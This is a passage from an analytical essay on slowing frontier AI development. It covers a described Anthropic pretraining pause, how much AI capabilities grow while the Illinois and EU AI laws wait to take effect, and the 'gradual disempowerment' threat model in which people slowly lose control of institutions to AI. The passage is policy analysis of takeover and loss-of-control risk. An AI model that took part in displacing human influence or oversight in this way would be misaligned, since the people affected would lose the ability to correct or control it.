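The six-week delay has little effect in the model because research continues during it. If software efficiency doubles every nine months, six weeks of research lets a company get about 11 per cent more out of the same chips when training begins. The shorter 14-day wait has more effect because it applies to every new model. It also sets a minimum for what Toby Ord calls the generation time.

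These estimates are uncertain, and Lifland thinks the one for the six-week delay is slightly too low. But even if it were ten times too low, the delay would gain less than a month.

It's also hard for outsiders to confirm that Anthropic slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. In an October filing, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. The author believes that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic still released three new models between September and November.

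Even a large slowdown might only undo the recent acceleration. METR estimates that Anthropic would have to halve its speed to return to its 2025 pace.

### What the time is for

Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous. With more time, people could find faults while the damage is small, alignment research could catch up, and legislatures could write laws.

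Faults sometimes show up early, as in the 2026 incidents, which caused little damage and taught developers a lot about how groups of agents behave. But Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By the same reasoning, an extra year with 2026 models won't reveal the most dangerous faults if those faults appear only in much stronger systems.

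Alignment research can use extra time only if companies assign people to it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, is moving more than 100 other employees, and has fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. These are the company's figures, but they suggest it is using the delay for more than publicity. Some useful work lies outside AI companies. Noah Smith mentions better security around biology laboratories in his introduction to an essay by the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

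Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough and thinks many years are necessary to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while America negotiates with China. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". They disagree mainly about how close anyone is to knowing how to align a superintelligence, which no experiment has yet settled.

Even a two-year slowdown would be hard to achieve, based on Amodei's own figures. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so giving up their entire lead would usually gain a year at most. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures to slow Chinese developers, such as chip export restrictions. Chinese companies might also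 slow down a little on their own, because they learn partly from American models.

### How far AI moves while a law waits

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Illinois shows how far AI could advance before a fairly quick law takes effect.

In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law requiring audits of AI developers starting in 2028, about 18 months later. Some estimates suggest that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, it would double 4.5 times before the audits begin, an increase of about 23-fold. If AI systems could finish a two-day job when the governor signed the law, they would be able to finish a two-month job by the first audit.

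The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027. The duties for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices now start in August 2028, a year later than planned.

The table below shows how much longer the tasks AI can complete would become during each wait. The first three rows cover the range of METR estimates that Williams cites, and the last shows a hypothetical successful slowdown.

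| Task length doubles every | Illinois audits, 18 months | EU postponement, 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 64 times | 40 times |
| 4 months | 23 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 6 times | 5 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 2.5 times |

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its main duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, 40 months later. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time.

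These numbers don't measure how much less useful the laws will become. METR's measure covers mostly software tasks, and it is no longer reliable for the best models. A hiring program also doesn't become more unfair because another AI can work for longer. An audit law should stay useful, since an auditor in 2028 will examine the models of 2028, but a law that lists particular dangers would become outdated much faster. The main drawback of the Illinois wait is that companies will train and release several generations of models before any audit under the law.

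A one-year take-off could begin and end between the signing of the Illinois law and the first audit. A ten-year take-off would give lawmakers time to pass six such laws in a row, correcting the mistakes of each in the next. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would give them time for roughly one such law.

Governments can also act much faster when they already have the power. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own models after officials judged it similarly capable. But emergency powers give the public little chance to see or challenge a decision. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only through a well-defined process, which a legislature would have to create.

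A legislature could also pass a law now that takes effect when AI reaches some threshold. Sarma and colleagues, who warn that yearly assessments may be too slow, suggest governments reassess their plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. AI may reach the first threshold soon. A model that could handle 16-hour tasks in March 2026 would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around the turn of the year if task length kept doubling every four months. Noah Smith's point that slowing AI works only if progress is steady applies to thresholds too, because AI would pass them in quick succession if progress were explosive.

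But more time doesn't guarantee that more laws will take effect. The EU had a law ready and chose to delay it, partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't finished. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should set standards in the meantime. He also wants any federal law to leave states free to go further, since a weak national law that overrode the Illinois one could prolong the wait.

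### Losing influence a little at a time

The case for slowing down assumes that the danger is a sudden loss of control, which people could prevent with enough warning. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control without any sudden event, even if no AI rebelled or deceived anyone.

They start with two reasons why large institutions serve people's interests. People influence institutions by voting, choosing what to buy and deciding what to believe, and institutions need people to function. A government that mistreats its citizens risks losing its taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can replace people in these roles, they lose that second source of influence.

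| | What it needs people for today | How AI could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | Machines do the work, and companies sell increasingly to one another |
| Culture | Writing, art, conversation and opinion | AI produces most of what people read and becomes company for many of them |
| State | Taxes, administration, policing and defence | AI companies pay most of the taxes, and machines do the rest |

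Competition drives the process. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human analysts in its army may fear falling behind its neighbours. Each decision to use AI may be sensible on its own, but the people who make these decisions may regret the overall result.

As these institutions depend less on people, people also have less influence through voting and spending. A household whose income is a tiny part of the economy has little influence over what companies produce. A vote matters less if officials rely on AI advice that no voter can understand, or if AI has shaped most of what voters believe.

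The losses also reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of the income can pay for lobbying and the media that shape opinion. A state that depends on those companies for revenue will protect them, and a public that gets its news and friendship from AI may see nothing wrong. Eventually, people might be unable to recover their influence or even meet their basic needs.

If officials handed over 5 per cent of their remaining decisions to AI each year, after 30 years they would make only about a fifth of the decisions they used to. People resist coups because they can see them happening, but in this case nobody could point to the year in which control passed to AI.

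Perfect alignment would not prevent this, because an AI that faithfully follows its owner's instructions can still replace a worker, a journalist or a tax inspector. If companies spent Amodei's extra year entirely on alignment, they would be no closer to solving the problem.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future but do not show how likely it is. They also treat humanity as losing power together, though some people would presumably own the machines and give them orders for a long time. The first stage could therefore look more like rule by a small group of owners and officials than rule by AI, although ordinary people would have lost their influence either way.

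### Repair, access and control

One reply is that people can repair their institutions during a slow decline, which leaves time for elections, court cases and experiments. Democracies have extended the vote, broken up monopolies and created welfare states, often in response to new technology. People could require human approval for important decisions or limit how much of a government's revenue comes from a few companies.

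But workers won many of those reforms when employers and armies needed them. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough comparison. A government that can pay its bills without taxing its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and many oil states are dictatorships. Norway, which already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil in 1969, is not. If the comparison holds, reform works best before the new source of wealth arrives, so a gradual take-off helps only countries that act in its early years.

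Another reply is that wide access to AI would spread power. A citizen with an excellent AI lawyer can challenge a ministry, and a small firm can do work that once required a large one. Altman's 2025 plan relied on this. The benefit is real and is easier to achieve on a gradual path, where no company is far ahead.

Using a system is different from controlling it, however. When Anthropic suspended two models in 2026, its customers lost access to them for weeks and could do nothing about it. The amount of computing each party has also matters. If a company sells half of its computing to 100 million users and keeps the other half, it has as much machine labour as all of its customers combined. If a company published its models for anyone to download, it could not withdraw them, but criminals could get them too, and users would still need chips to run them.

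Slowing AI down can reduce or increase concentration. A waiting period that applies only to the most advanced model weakens the leader by letting rivals catch up. If the rule applies to every new model above a fixed level of ability, the companies already above that level keep their lead, and newcomers face the same costs with less money. The Chinese complaint about regulatory monopolies is self-interested, but letting leading companies design the rules does carry that danger.

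Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would protect people from some misuse and make change look more gradual from outside. But only developers would then have the most capable systems, and they could keep using them to build better ones. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would know how far these systems were ahead of public ones, though the public would learn this only if the evaluators were free to publish their findings.
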